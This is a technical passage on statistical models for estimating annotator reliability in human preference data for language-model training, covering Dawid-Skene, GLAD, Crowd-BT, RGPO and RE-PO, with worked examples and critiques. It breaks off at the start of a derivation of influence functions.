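Huang and colleagues formulate the model for comparisons. Each comparison $i$ has an unobserved true label: A is better, B is better, or the two tie. Each annotator $j$ has a confusion matrix $C^{(j)}$, whose entry $C^{(j)}_{tk}$ is the probability that the annotator gives label $k$ when the true label is $t$. The matrix can record habits that a single accuracy figure would not show. For example, an annotator who dislikes committing might call a tie on 35% of the comparisons where A is truly better. Another who favours the response on the left might be correct 95% of the time when the left response is better, but only 60% of the time when the right response is better.

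The matrix only shows habits that correlate with the labels. If A means the response on the left, and the annotation tool places responses at random, a preference for longer responses looks like ordinary inaccuracy. An auditor who suspects an annotator of this preference could rename the responses before fitting the model, so that A is always the longer one.

The model makes two strong assumptions. An annotator's error rates are the same on every comparison with a given true label, and annotators' errors are independent once the true label is fixed. Independence means that if one annotator gets a comparison wrong, the next is no more likely to get it wrong than usual. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) describes this independence as the key assumption, and as a simplification that has nevertheless worked well in practice. It lets the probability of all the labels on one comparison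 be a simple product, added up over the possible true labels:

$$P(y_i) = \sum_{t} p_t \prod_{j \in \mathcal{A}_i} C^{(j)}_{t,\,y_{ij}}$$

Here $p_t$ is the share of comparisons whose true label is $t$, $\mathcal{A}_i$ is the set of annotators who judged comparison $i$, and $y_{ij}$ is the label annotator $j$ gave comparison $i$. Multiplying this quantity over all comparisons gives the likelihood of the dataset. Fitting the model means finding the confusion matrices and shares that maximize this likelihood.

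### Alternating between labels and error rates

If auditors knew the true labels, they could find everyone's error rates by counting. If they knew the error rates, Bayes' rule would give the probable true labels. Expectation-maximisation (EM) starts from a guess, often the majority vote, and alternates between the two calculations. The expectation step computes the probability $\gamma_{it}$ that comparison $i$ has true label $t$, given the current error rates:

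$$\gamma_{it} = \frac{p_t \prod_{j} C^{(j)}_{t,\,y_{ij}}}{\sum_{t'} p_{t'} \prod_{j} C^{(j)}_{t',\,y_{ij}}}$$

The maximisation step then recounts the errors, using these probabilities as fractions of a comparison:

$$C^{(j)}_{tk} \leftarrow \frac{\sum_{i \in \mathcal{I}_j,\; y_{ij}=k} \gamma_{it}}{\sum_{i \in \mathcal{I}_j} \gamma_{it}}, \qquad p_t \leftarrow \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \gamma_{it}$$

where $\mathcal{I}_j$ is the set of comparisons that annotator $j$ judged and $N$ is the total number of comparisons.

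Suppose there are no ties and three annotators have accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, whichever response is better. The first votes for A and the other two vote for B. Before the votes, A and B are equally likely to be better. The first vote multiplies the odds on A by 0.9/0.1 = 9, and each of the other two multiplies them by 0.4/0.6 = 2/3. The odds are then 9 × (2/3)² = 4, so A is the better response with probability 0.8, even though most of the annotators chose B. In the maximisation step, this comparison counts as 0.8 of a correct label for the first annotator and 0.2 of a correct label for each of the others.

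Bonald and Combes (2016), in *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing*, prove that when the accuracies are known, the best possible rule is a weighted vote in which an annotator with accuracy $a$ has weight $\ln\frac{a}{1-a}$. An annotator with accuracy 0.9 has weight 2.20 and one with accuracy 0.6 has weight 0.41, so six annotators with accuracy 0.6 would have to agree to outvote one with accuracy 0.9.

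In practice the accuracies are unknown at the start. Suppose the same three people judge 1,000 comparisons and the votes fall exactly as the model predicts. They all agree on 340, the first annotator is outvoted on 180, and the second and third are each outvoted on 240. Treating the majority as correct gives starting accuracies of 0.82, 0.76 and 0.76, which are in the right order but far too close together. After seven rounds of EM the estimates are 0.78, 0.64 and 0.64, which give the first annotator a slightly better than even chance of being right when outvoted. That annotator's estimate needs a few hundred more rounds to come within a percentage point of the true value, 0.9.

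EM never lowers the likelihood, but it can stop at a local maximum, so the description "slow but sure" in Dawid and Skene's abstract is a little too strong. An annotator's accuracy estimate also gets stuck if it reaches exactly 0 or 1, because that annotator's vote then has infinite weight. In *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels*, Gao and Zhou (2013) avoid this by keeping every estimate slightly away from 0 and 1. They prove that, with a good starting point and symmetric errors, the share of wrongly inferred labels falls exponentially as the number of annotators per item grows.

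### Accuracy from agreement alone

The EM formulas don't make it obvious why error rates are recoverable without an answer key. Agreement rates show it more directly. Two annotators with accuracies $a_1$ and $a_2$ agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is $c = a_1a_2 + (1-a_1)(1-a_2)$, which rearranges to

$$2c - 1 = (2a_1 - 1)(2a_2 - 1)$$

An annotator's edge over guessing is $2a-1$, which is 0 for someone who flips a coin and 1 for someone who is always right. Each observed agreement rate therefore gives the product of two annotators' edges.

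In the example, the first annotator agrees with each of the others on 58% of comparisons, and those two agree with each other on 52%. The products of edges are 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04. Multiplying the two products that involve the first annotator and dividing by the third cancels everyone else's edge:

$$(2a_1-1)^2 = \frac{0.16 \times 0.16}{0.04} = 0.64$$

The first annotator's edge is 0.8, so their accuracy is 0.9. Dividing 0.16 by 0.8 gives each of the others an edge of 0.2 and an accuracy of 0.6. Bonald and Combes turn this calculation into a non-iterative algorithm. To estimate one annotator's edge, the algorithm uses the two other annotators whose agreement with each other is furthest from chance, which keeps the division as stable as possible.

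Two annotators are too few because their agreement rate gives one equation with two unknown accuracies. An agreement rate of 58% fits accuracies of 0.9 and 0.6, but also 0.7 and 0.7, or 1.0 and 0.58. Adding a third annotator who guesses at random doesn't help, since that person agrees with each of the others half the time, however accurate they are. Bonald and Combes show that at least three annotators must do better or worse than chance for the model to determine everyone's accuracy.

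Even then, two solutions always remain. Accuracies of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4 produce the same agreement rates as 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, because the product of two negative edges is positive. This mirror image reverses every inferred label, and more data of the same kind cannot rule it out. *On the Impossibility of Convex Inference in Human Computation* (2014) lists the usual assumptions for choosing between the two: that every annotator is right at least half the time, that the average annotator is, or that one particular annotator is. Gao and Zhou use the average, and reverse every accuracy and every label if it comes out below one half. A trusted validation set would also show which solution is correct if the same annotators had labelled some of it.

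It is reasonable to assume that most annotators are reliable, but for preferences this assumption also determines which labels count as true. Huang and colleagues treat their latent label as a summary of conflicting judgements, "not intended to force a single objectively correct answer". If most annotators share the parent's taste for everyday explanations of vaccines, the summary will reflect that taste, and the nurse's considered preferences will count as errors. The model estimates how often each annotator departs from a weighted consensus, which can differ a great deal from the share of labels the annotator would withdraw on review.

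### Fewer parameters, harder comparisons and wandering attention

Researchers have changed nearly every part of the original model. *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014) points out that with $L$ possible labels, a full confusion matrix has $L(L-1)$ free parameters for each annotator and often overfits small datasets. If ties are allowed, there are three labels and so six parameters per annotator. Assuming symmetric errors, as in the worked examples, reduces this to one but hides habits such as favouring the left response. A prior can also reduce overfitting by pulling estimates based on little data towards a typical value. *E3mo-Bench* (2026), a benchmark based on pairwise human judgements of emotion, puts such a prior on each annotator's reliability.

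Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, drop the assumption that all items are equally hard. In their model, called GLAD, the probability that annotator $j$ labels item $i$ correctly is

$$P(\text{correct}) = \sigma(\alpha_j \beta_i)$$

where $\alpha_j$ is the annotator's ability and $\beta_i > 0$ is how easy the item is. An annotator with ability 2 is right 88% of the time when $\beta_i = 1$ but only 55% of the time when $\beta_i = 0.1$. Negative ability describes someone who can tell the answers apart but reverses them, through malice or a consistent misunderstanding.

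Whitehill and colleagues tested GLAD on 1,000 simulated images, half of them easy enough for everyone to label correctly. On the hard half, good labellers were right 95% of the time and bad ones 54%. GLAD mislabelled 4.5% of all images, Dawid-Skene 8.4% and majority voting 11.2%. The paper gives the ratio of good to bad labellers as 25 to 1, which must be a mistake. A majority vote would almost never fail if 48 of 50 labellers were good, but would have roughly the reported 11% error rate if 48 were bad.

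GLAD does better because the easy images make every labeller look competent. Averaged over both halves, the bad labellers are right 77% of the time and the good ones 97.5%, so Dawid-Skene should end up weighting a good labeller's vote about three times as heavily as a bad one's. On the hard images, where the weights matter, the correct ratio is about 18. GLAD's drawback is that it has to estimate an extra parameter for every item. With only four votes on a comparison, an even split could mean that the comparison is hard or that two of the annotators are poor, and the votes give little evidence of which.

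Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, question whether a comparison has a true label. In their model, an annotator judges carefully with probability $\eta$ and otherwise flips a coin. Careful annotators can still disagree. If 60% of the population prefers response A, a careful annotator chooses A with probability 60%. The unobserved variable is whether the annotator was paying attention, so the model does not treat an honest minority view as an error.

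Close calls reveal almost nothing about whether an annotator is paying attention. Suppose an expert's judgements are drawn from the same population as the annotators'. Where 95% of people prefer one response, a fully attentive annotator agrees with the expert about 90% of the time, and one who is attentive half the time agrees about 70% of the time. Where opinion splits 60 to 40, those rates are 52% and 51%. Liu and colleagues calculate that on three preference datasets full of close calls, even an ideal test would need 100 to 500 labels to identify an inattentive annotator.

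They recommend showing annotators some comparisons twice. In their model, the two labels match with probability

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\eta(1-\delta)}{2}$$

where $\delta$ is the chance that a careful annotator wavers and in effect guesses the second time. The split of opinion in the population no longer appears in the formula, so close calls are no obstacle. But only the product $\eta(1-\delta)$ is estimable, so inattention and honest wavering look the same. The formula also includes lapses of attention only on the first pass. If attention can lapse independently each time and careful judgements never waver, the match rate is $\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\eta^2}{2}$. The 68% repeat rate in the ten-person retest would then mean that people were attentive for 60% of their labels and guessed the rest.

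### The reward model in place of repeated labels

Repeated labels are expensive, and Anthropic-HH has none. The alternative is to check each annotator against scores learned from everyone's comparisons. Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, did this for ranking collections of items such as documents. Their model, Crowd-BT, adds to the Bradley-Terry model a probability $q_j$ that annotator $j$ reports the true preference and does not flip it:

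$$P_j(A \succ B) = q_j\,\sigma(\Delta) + (1-q_j)\,\sigma(-\Delta)$$

where $\Delta$ is A's score minus B's. With $q_j = 1$ this is the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. With $q_j = 0.5$ the probability is one half whatever the scores, so the annotator's labels have no influence on them. With $q_j = 0$ the model reads every label backwards. If careful judgements follow the Bradley-Terry model, Liu and colleagues' attentive-or-random annotator is a special case, with $q_j = (1+\eta)/2$.

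Crowd-BT can assess a label even when no one else compared the same pair. If several annotators prefer document 1 to document 2, and others prefer document 2 to document 3, then someone who prefers document 3 to document 1 has probably made a mistake. The likelihood can have several peaks, so Chen and colleagues first fit the scores with every $q_j$ set to 1. This relies on most annotators being good.

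Most responses in a preference dataset appear in only one or a few comparisons, so chains like this rarely form. A reward model links comparisons that share no responses, because it gives similar scores to similar responses. *Inferring object rankings based on noisy pairwise comparisons from multiple annotators* (Gupta and Narayanan, 2018) shows how to fit this into EM, using a simple ranking model that scores items from their features. In the expectation step, the ranking model's prediction for each pair replaces the overall share $p_t$.

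Suppose a reward model prefers A by a margin of 1.5, which means odds of about 4.5 to 1 that A is better, and an annotator chooses B. If the annotator's accuracy is 0.6, those odds fall to 4.5 × 0.4/0.6 = 3, so the label is wrong with probability 0.75. The same label from an annotator with an accuracy of 0.9 would be wrong with probability 0.33. The maximisation step sets each annotator's accuracy to the average probability that their labels are right, then retrains the reward model on the revised labels. Cao and colleagues use much the same loop, but replace the reward model with the language model being trained.

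Combining Dawid-Skene with an image classifier can greatly reduce the number of labels needed. Liao, Kar and Fidler (2021) tested this in *Towards Good Practices for Efficiently Annotating Large-Scale Image Classification Datasets*, using simulated annotators whose error patterns came from real workers. On about 126,000 images, the combined system reached 80% label accuracy with an average of 0.35 labels per image, while Dawid-Skene alone needed 6.7 times as many. Image categories are probably easier to predict than preferences, so the gain for reward models could be much smaller.

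Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, use a different formula, in a study where a reward model learns to score the behaviour of simulated robots. They multiply the margin by a signed trust coefficient $\alpha_j$:

$$P_j(A \succ B) = \sigma(\alpha_j \Delta)$$

Positive trust means the annotator tends to agree with the reward model, zero means the labels carry no information, and negative trust means the labels are systematically reversed. This resembles GLAD, with the size of the margin measuring how easy the comparison is. In practice, it differs from Crowd-BT on the obvious comparisons. The table gives the chance that each kind of annotator chooses the higher-scoring response.

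| Margin | Ordinary Bradley-Terry | Crowd-BT, $q_j = 0.9$ | Signed trust, $\alpha_j = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 60% | 56% |
| 2 | 88% | 80% | 73% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 90% | 95% |

The Crowd-BT annotator still errs 10% of the time no matter how wide the margin is, like someone who misclicks. The low-trust annotator struggles with fine distinctions but rarely gets an obvious one wrong, which better fits a lack of expertise.

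Training adjusts trust and scores together. If an annotator with trust 1 picks the higher-scoring response at a margin of 2, the gradient raises their trust slightly. If they pick the lower-scoring one, it lowers their trust about seven times as much. An annotator who follows the Bradley-Terry model picks the higher-scoring response about seven times as often, so on average these changes roughly cancel.

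The mirror ambiguity also arises here. Reversing the sign of every score and every trust coefficient changes none of the predicted labels, but a policy trained on the reversed scores would learn to produce the worst responses. Hosseini and colleagues address this by starting with all scores at zero and all trust coefficients equal, so that the first update is an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit in which the majority determines the direction. In simulations with three reliable annotators and one who reversed the labels, this method found the correct direction in all 200 runs, compared with 36% of runs that started from large random scores. With one reliable annotator and three who reversed the labels, it never found the correct direction.

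Their proof that the data determine scores and trust, up to this reversal and a change of scale, requires annotators to share some comparisons. This is because a trust of 0.5 on comparisons with margins of 2 predicts the same labels as a trust of 1 on comparisons with margins of 1. If one person labels only poems and another only code, we can't tell from the labels whether the second person is less reliable or the code responses are closer in quality. A shared reward model still links the two annotators, because updating it on one annotator's labels changes its scores on the other's comparisons. Hosseini and colleagues describe this link as a feature of the training, not a guarantee.

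### Where the inference breaks down

Shared errors do the most damage. Return to the three annotators with accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, and suppose that the second and third both pick the longer response every time. Each is still right on 60% of comparisons and still agrees with the first annotator on 58%, but they now agree with each other on 100%. The same calculation as before gives

$$(2a_1-1)^2 = \frac{0.16 \times 0.16}{1} = 0.0256$$

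The first annotator's estimated accuracy falls to 0.58, while the two who only look at length are estimated to be perfectly accurate. The auditor could not detect this error from the three agreement rates.

With more annotators, a group whose members err together may be detectable. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (Traganitis and Giannakis, 2021) shows that when errors are independent, each pairwise agreement rate depends only on the two annotators' confusion matrices and on how common each label is. This gives the table of agreement rates a simple structure, which shared errors can break. The method uses this to split annotators into two groups, but it needs either one trusted annotator or an honest majority to tell which group to believe. (A later section discusses deliberate collusion.) Simulations that flip labels at random never contain shared errors. Liao and colleagues found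 that even a milder simplification, spreading each worker's mistakes evenly over all the wrong answers, made annotation look considerably more efficient than it was with realistic mistakes.

Sparse data makes the estimates unstable. Over 1,000 shared comparisons, chance alone moves an observed agreement rate by about three percentage points either way. If the second and third annotators in the original example agreed on 53% of comparisons instead of 52%, the first annotator's estimated accuracy would fall from 0.90 to 0.83. At 51%, it would be 1.07, which is impossible. This estimate is unusually sensitive because the second and third annotators are close to guessing. With three accuracies of 0.8, a one-point change in one agreement rate moves the estimates by about a point or less. In Bonald and Combes's bounds, halving the edges of the most informative annotators multiplies the number of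 comparisons needed by 16, and halving the share of comparisons that each person labels multiplies it by four.

Each comparison in MultiPref has four labels, and an average pair of annotators shares only two to four comparisons. EM pools the evidence across pairs, so an annotator with 225 labels is compared with other annotators' votes 675 times. But most of those annotators' accuracies are also uncertain. If an annotator has only a dozen labels, their score mostly reflects the prior.

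If the model ignores differences in difficulty between comparisons, its accuracy estimates are biased even when data is plentiful. Suppose all annotators are equally skilled, with an accuracy of 0.95 on easy comparisons and 0.55 on hard ones, and half the comparisons are hard. Their true average accuracy is 0.75. Any two of them agree on 70.5% of comparisons, which the formula converts into an accuracy of 0.82. The model overestimates everyone's accuracy because annotators make most of their mistakes on the hard comparisons, and so make the same mistakes more often than they would if their errors were independent.

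The way comparisons are assigned can also create false differences between annotators. If one group labels only easy comparisons and another only hard ones, equally skilled annotators will get scores of 0.95 and 0.55. Huang and colleagues claim that their reliability scores account for difficulty because they infer the error rates and true labels together. That helps a little, since disagreeing with a narrow majority lowers an annotator's score less than disagreeing with a nearly unanimous one. But their model has no term for difficulty, so it can't correct for one annotator receiving harder comparisons than another.

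Gao and Zhou describe a case in which Dawid-Skene does worse than a simple majority vote. Half the annotators are right 80% of the time on common items and guess on rare ones, while the other half guess on common items and are right 80% of the time on rare ones. Suppose five physicians and five vets judge the same 10,000 medical comparisons, of which 100 are about veterinary medicine. The vets' overall accuracy is about 50%, so the model gives their votes almost no weight. The labels for the veterinary comparisons then depend on the physicians' guesses, and about half of them are wrong. An unweighted majority vote would get 84% of them right. GLAD wouldn't fix this, because it assigns each comparison a single difficulty for all annotators, and here the difficulty depends on who is judging.

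## What have reliability models found in real preference data?

Two teams have fitted reliability models to MultiPref, which records who gave each label. Huang and colleagues used the Dawid-Skene model in their training method, RGPO (Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization). In RE-PO (Robust Enhanced Policy Optimization), Cao and colleagues compared each annotator's labels with the preferences of the language model being trained. Both teams estimated a reliability score for each of the 227 annotators, trained policies on the adjusted data, and measured how often those policies won head-to-head comparisons.

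### Scores for 227 annotators

Huang and colleagues' scores average 0.646, and most lie between 0.5 and 0.8. Each score is the average of an annotator's accuracy on three kinds of comparison: those where A is truly better, those where B is, and true ties. A score of 0.646 therefore doesn't mean that 65% of an annotator's labels are correct. An annotator who never calls a tie, but picks the better response 97% of the time when there is one, gets zero for ties and about 0.65 overall. Pure guessing gives about 0.33. A score near the average could come from a fairly careless annotator or from an excellent one who never calls a tie.

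A long tail of annotators scored below 0.4. Huang and colleagues found that most of them had labelled too few comparisons for the model to estimate their reliability. An auditor who dismissed the lowest scorers would therefore mostly be removing people whose reliability is largely unknown.

The usual remedy is shrinkage, which pulls each estimate towards the average, more strongly when there is less data behind it. Suppose true scores have a standard deviation of 0.08 around 0.646, and treat the score as a simple proportion. A raw score of 0.35 from 12 labels would move to about 0.57, while the same score from 300 labels would move only to 0.38. Raj's *PEBS* applied shrinkage to the PRISM dataset to correct for rating habits, such as rating everything high or using only part of the scale. Adjusting for each person's habits reduced the error in predicting their other ratings by 8.6%, compared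 with using one adjustment for everyone.

Cao and colleagues also found a reliable majority and a tail of annotators with low scores, and the pattern held for two base models and several starting values. Both teams scored the same 227 people, so comparing their lists would be an easy test. If the lists disagreed about who was unreliable, at least one of them would be wrong. MultiPref also allows a check without new labels. Annotators marked 293 of their 41,844 labels as random guesses and another 1,419 as "not confident", so a good reliability model should rate those labels as unusually doubtful.

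The HelpSteer2 scores are harder to interpret because each belongs to one of six positions in the list of ratings, not to an individual person. The scores ranged from 0.479 to 0.699. Ratings in the first three positions were higher and varied less, while those in the fourth and fifth showed larger gaps between the two responses. Huang and colleagues take these differences as evidence that annotation quality really does vary between positions.

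The way the ratings were collected offers a simpler explanation. A fourth and fifth annotator joined only when the first three ratings were far apart. If the lists keep the order of collection, the later positions contain mostly contested responses and would differ from the first three even if all annotators were equally skilled. Huang and colleagues' model has no term for difficulty, so it can't separate the two explanations.

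### Nearly a third of comparisons become ties

Estimating annotator reliability more than doubled the share of comparisons inferred to be ties in two datasets. When Huang and colleagues gave every annotator's vote equal weight, 12.27% of MultiPref comparisons came out as ties. With RGPO, which estimates reliability, 29.03% did. On HelpSteer2, the share rose from 11.71% to 31.90%. They conclude that equal voting forces a winner on many ambiguous comparisons.

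That is plausible, given how often MultiPref annotators disagree. But a latent-class model doesn't guarantee that its "tie" class contains only responses of equal quality. The model can often fit comparisons with mixed votes best by putting them in the tie class and estimating that annotators label ties erratically. Some of the new ties may therefore be comparisons where one response is better but the difference is hard to recognise, or where two groups of annotators firmly prefer different responses.

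Huang and colleagues remove ties before training, which on MultiPref leaves 7,424 comparisons for RGPO, 19% fewer than the 9,177 left for the equal-vote baseline. Training time per pass through the data also fell by 19%. They attribute the time saving to less noise and to their weighting scheme, but the smaller dataset is enough to explain it.

RGPO then weights the remaining comparisons by how strongly reliable annotators agree. It adds up the reliability scores behind each response, ignoring tie votes, and calculates the entropy $H_i$ of the split, which is 0 for a unanimous vote and 1 for an even one. The weight is

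$$\tilde{s}_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tanh\frac{1-H_i}{\lambda}+1\right)$$

With the default $\lambda = 1$ and equally reliable annotators, a unanimous vote has weight 0.88, a three-to-one vote 0.59 and an even split 0.50. An even split therefore keeps more than half the weight of a unanimous vote. Tie votes don't count, so two votes for A and two ties get as much weight as four votes for A.

### Do the policies improve?

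Both teams trained policies with direct preference optimisation (DPO) and its variants. DPO trains the language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, making chosen responses more likely relative to rejected ones. Both teams evaluated the policies with AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model compares answers to 805 instructions with those of an older GPT-4 model. AlpacaEval 2 reports a raw win rate and one corrected for the judge's bias toward longer answers. Huang and colleagues also used Arena-Hard, which has 500 harder prompts.

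The table gives Huang and colleagues' results for Llama-3-8B trained on MultiPref with DPO, as percentages of comparisons won.

| Training data | AlpacaEval 2, raw | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal votes | 39.5 | 35.6 | 43.7 |
| Equal votes, low-confidence labels removed | 38.7 | 36.1 | 45.2 |
| Agreement weights, without reliability estimation | 39.0 | 35.8 | 42.5 |
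| Reliability estimation, without agreement weights | 40.1 | 37.5 | 45.4 |
| Full RGPO | 40.7 | 38.3 | 46.6 |

Reliability estimation alone added 0.6 to 1.9 points, and agreement weights helped only when combined with it. Huang and colleagues argue from the second row that RGPO does more than remove doubtful data. However, the confidence filter removed only 1,712 individual labels, about 4% of the total, whereas RGPO discarded 1,753 more whole comparisons than the baseline did. A fairer control would drop the 1,753 comparisons with the closest votes, without estimating anyone's reliability, to test whether those estimates are needed.

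Across two datasets, two base models, three training methods and three win rates, RGPO improved 32 of 36 results. Fifteen gains were statistically significant, and ten of those came from one DPO variant, SimPO. On HelpSteer2, ordinary SimPO training cut Llama's raw win rate from 31.6% to 12.3%. RGPO raised it to 25.6%, which was still lower than without any training on the comparisons.

The smaller gains are fragile. Changing only $\lambda$ moved the length-controlled win rate on MultiPref between 36.1% and 39.1%, with no clear trend. The rate was 38.3% at $\lambda = 1$, 36.4% at 2.5 and 39.1% at 3. Huang and colleagues list a single random seed, so chance differences between training runs could be about as large as the gains in the table.

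RE-PO produced larger gains on MultiPref. Cao and colleagues report that length-controlled win rates rose from 28.8% to 31.8% for Mistral-7B and from 36.7% to 41.1% for Llama-3-8B, and that the gains persisted with a different judge. But their biggest improvement, from 28.5% to 35.5% for Mistral, came from a dataset with no annotator identities. They treated all its labels as one annotator's, so the method could not have gained by distinguishing careful annotators from careless ones. It must have gained by giving less weight to individual labels that were implausible under the policy.

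That seven-point gain also depended on the reliability assumed at the start. Cao and colleagues started from 90%, and starting from 55%, 75% or 99% instead reduced the gain to between 2.4 and 2.9 points. A cruder approach that treats every label as slightly uncertain had a higher length-controlled win rate than RE-PO in two of eight combinations of base model and training method.

None of these results shows that the labels the two methods discounted were wrong. Removing correct labels on close comparisons could also raise a win rate, because the policy learns little from them, and so could removing labels that reflect unusual tastes the automated judge doesn't share. Cao and colleagues come closer to direct evidence with examples of labels their method discounted, in which the annotator had chosen an off-topic response or one that didn't fit the prompt, but selected examples don't give an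 error rate. To estimate one, people would have to recheck a sample of discounted labels, mixed with randomly chosen ones, without knowing which were which.

### Tests with known answers

Some crowdsourced comparisons do have right answers. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) used a dataset of about 250,000 judgements, made by 4,091 workers, about which of two faces was older. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model ordered 79.0% of pairs correctly, and the best model with a reliability term for each worker ordered 79.2% correctly. On a smaller dataset about the reading difficulty of texts, the improvement was from 68.0% to 70.0%.

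The gain on faces was probably tiny partly because the dataset's creators had already removed workers who failed test questions about pairs with a large age gap. Each face also appeared in about 55 comparisons, so random mistakes could average out. When Shejole and colleagues added simulated workers who guessed, always chose the same side or reversed the right answer, the ordinary model's ranking got much worse. The reliability models' rankings worsened far less, even when 44% of workers were simulated. The benefit of estimating reliability therefore depends heavily on how many bad annotators remain after routine quality control.

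Cao and colleagues ran a similar check on language data. They took GPT-4o's labels as correct, added random errors to copies of a preference dataset, and found that RE-PO's estimates closely matched the true reliability of one or two simulated annotators. But RE-PO assumes that errors are random, so the test couldn't show how it handles a bias that annotators share.

The test questions used to screen the face-dataset workers were golden questions, which are items with known answers that a developer mixes in with ordinary work. For preferences, a developer has to use comparisons on which nearly everyone would agree. Suppose careful annotators choose the expected response 95% of the time, and a half-attentive annotator judges carefully half the time and otherwise guesses at random. With 20 golden questions and a pass mark of 17, about 98% of careful annotators would pass, compared with about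 16% of half-attentive ones.

Such easy golden questions measure attention more than expertise. The annotator who preferred the fluent but wrong definition of a p-value would probably pass. Someone who always picks the longer response would probably pass too, if the expected answers are longer. A developer could catch the annotator who favors length by including questions where the shorter response is clearly better. Golden questions may also improve annotators' work, because a company can tie pay to the results. Liu and colleagues model annotation as a contract in which the company sets the terms and the annotator then decides how much care to take.

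Chatbot users who pick between two responses to their own prompts are harder to test, because each comparison gets only one label and the company can't easily insert a golden question. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes generating the two responses with different models, or with different versions of one model. How often a user picks the stronger model's response is then evidence of how careful they are. If that response is better 70% of the time, a careful user will choose it about 70% of the time and a random clicker 50%. Someone who pays attention half the time will choose it 60% of the time, and it takes roughly 100 labels to tell that person from the random clicker. The method estimates each user's quality by expectation-maximisation and filters out labels from low-quality users. A user who has good reasons for preferring the weaker model's style may be mistaken for a careless one.

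### Expertise that varies by subject

A single reliability score per person also can't show that a physician may judge human medicine more reliably than veterinary medicine. Singhal, Laidlaw and Dragan addressed this in 2025 with Reliability-Aware Preference Learning (RAPL). According to Hosseini and colleagues, RAPL estimates how reliable each judgement is and weights the reward model's training accordingly.

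*Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, a workshop paper, takes a similar approach, adjusting the Bradley-Terry model for how well an annotator's label is likely to match what they would want if they could judge the responses properly. In a test where annotators were likely to be unreliable, the resulting preference models gave more weight to factual accuracy than models from existing methods. This result is more informative than a higher win rate because it shows a change in a specific quality that poorly informed annotators tend to miss.

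Czempin and colleagues (2025) learn a reward model and annotators' expertise together. According to Hosseini and colleagues, they multiply the margin by a coefficient that depends on both the annotator and the context:

$$P_j(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(\beta_j(x)\,\Delta\big), \qquad \beta_j(x) \ge 0$$

When two responses' scores differ by 2, an annotator with $\beta_j(x) = 1$ chooses the higher-scoring one 88% of the time. If the same annotator's coefficient falls to 0.2 on an unfamiliar subject, they choose it 60% of the time. Because the coefficient can't be negative, the model can ignore labels from someone who deliberately mislabels, but it can't reverse them. Czempin and colleagues tested the method on fixed datasets of one-step decisions, and used a trusted validation set to choose which version of the trained model to keep.

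Estimating expertise by subject needs far more labels. MultiPref's 41,844 labels average about 184 per annotator, or about 18 per subject if each person's labels covered ten subjects equally. Even if the right answers were known, an accuracy estimate of 80% on one subject would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points either way. Sharing information between similar prompts can reduce that margin, but only if expertise carries over between them.

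### What happens to a coherent minority

Suppose 80% of annotators like explanations in everyday language and 20% like technical ones. The difference decides their preference on 30% of comparisons, and on the other 70% both groups want the same response. Everyone is careful and reports their own preference correctly 95% of the time. A model with one true label per comparison will usually adopt the majority's preference as the truth. Members of the majority then score about 0.95, and members of the minority score

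$$0.7 \times 0.95 + 0.3 \times 0.05 = 0.68$$

A member of the majority who labeled 60% of comparisons at random would get the same score. If two people from the majority disagreed with two from the minority about how technical an explanation should be, the model would side with the majority pair with a probability of about 0.99.

RE-PO can even train the policy against a minority label. Suppose the policy has learned the majority's taste and gives a minority annotator's choice a probability of 10%. If the annotator's reliability is 0.68, RE-PO estimates a 19% chance that the label is correct and puts the other 81% of the weight on the response the annotator rejected. Methods with signed trust coefficients can reverse an annotator's labels altogether if the annotator disagrees with the consensus often enough. Hosseini and colleagues warn that this could override valid minority preferences.

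Asking people to judge the same comparisons again would separate the two annotators who scored 0.68. The careful minority member would give the same answer about 90% of the time, compared with about 56% for the coin-flipper if their attention lapsed independently on each occasion. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* proposes weighting each annotator's labels by this kind of self-consistency. It suggests either averaging the results of its consistency tests or using the lowest result, in which case one serious inconsistency is enough to disqualify someone.

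Agreement between annotators can also help distinguish a minority with shared opinions from annotators who are independently careless, because minority members agree with each other more often. In the example, minority members and coin-flippers each agree with the majority on 66% of comparisons, but two minority members agree with each other on 90%, compared with 56% for two coin-flippers.

Crowd-PrefRL (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) uses patterns of agreement to estimate users' reliability and look for minority viewpoints, without needing known correct labels. In preliminary simulations, it could detect that a minority was present. Policies trained on its combined labels usually did better than those trained on majority votes, especially when users' error rates varied widely. Hosseini and colleagues note that every user labelled every comparison in these tests. In MultiPref, pairs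 of annotators share so few comparisons that an auditor would have to pool data from many pairs to find a cluster. A good first check would be whether the domain experts agree with one another more than with the other annotators.

Annotators who all skim and pick the longer response would form a cluster too, so the auditor still has to read the disputed comparisons or ask the annotators about them to learn whether a cluster reflects legitimate tastes. Reliability models also can't recover minority preferences that were removed before the data was released. HelpSteer2's contractor and researchers, for example, discarded the work of people who consistently disagreed with others.

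## How does gradient-based attribution score a single comparison?

Gradient-based attribution scores a comparison by its label's effect on the reward model, regardless of who gave the label. The influence score estimates how the loss on the trusted validation set would have changed if the comparison had counted slightly more in training. If the loss would have risen, the score is positive, which marks the comparison as suspect.

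Retraining the reward model without a comparison directly measures that comparison's effect, but scoring the whole dataset this way requires a separate retraining run for each comparison. Influence functions, a technique from 1970s statistics, estimate all of these effects from a single trained model.

### The influence formula

Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, derive the formula step by step. Training looks for the parameters $\theta^*$ that minimise the average loss over $n$ comparisons. Now give comparison $k$ a little extra weight $\varepsilon$. The best parameters become

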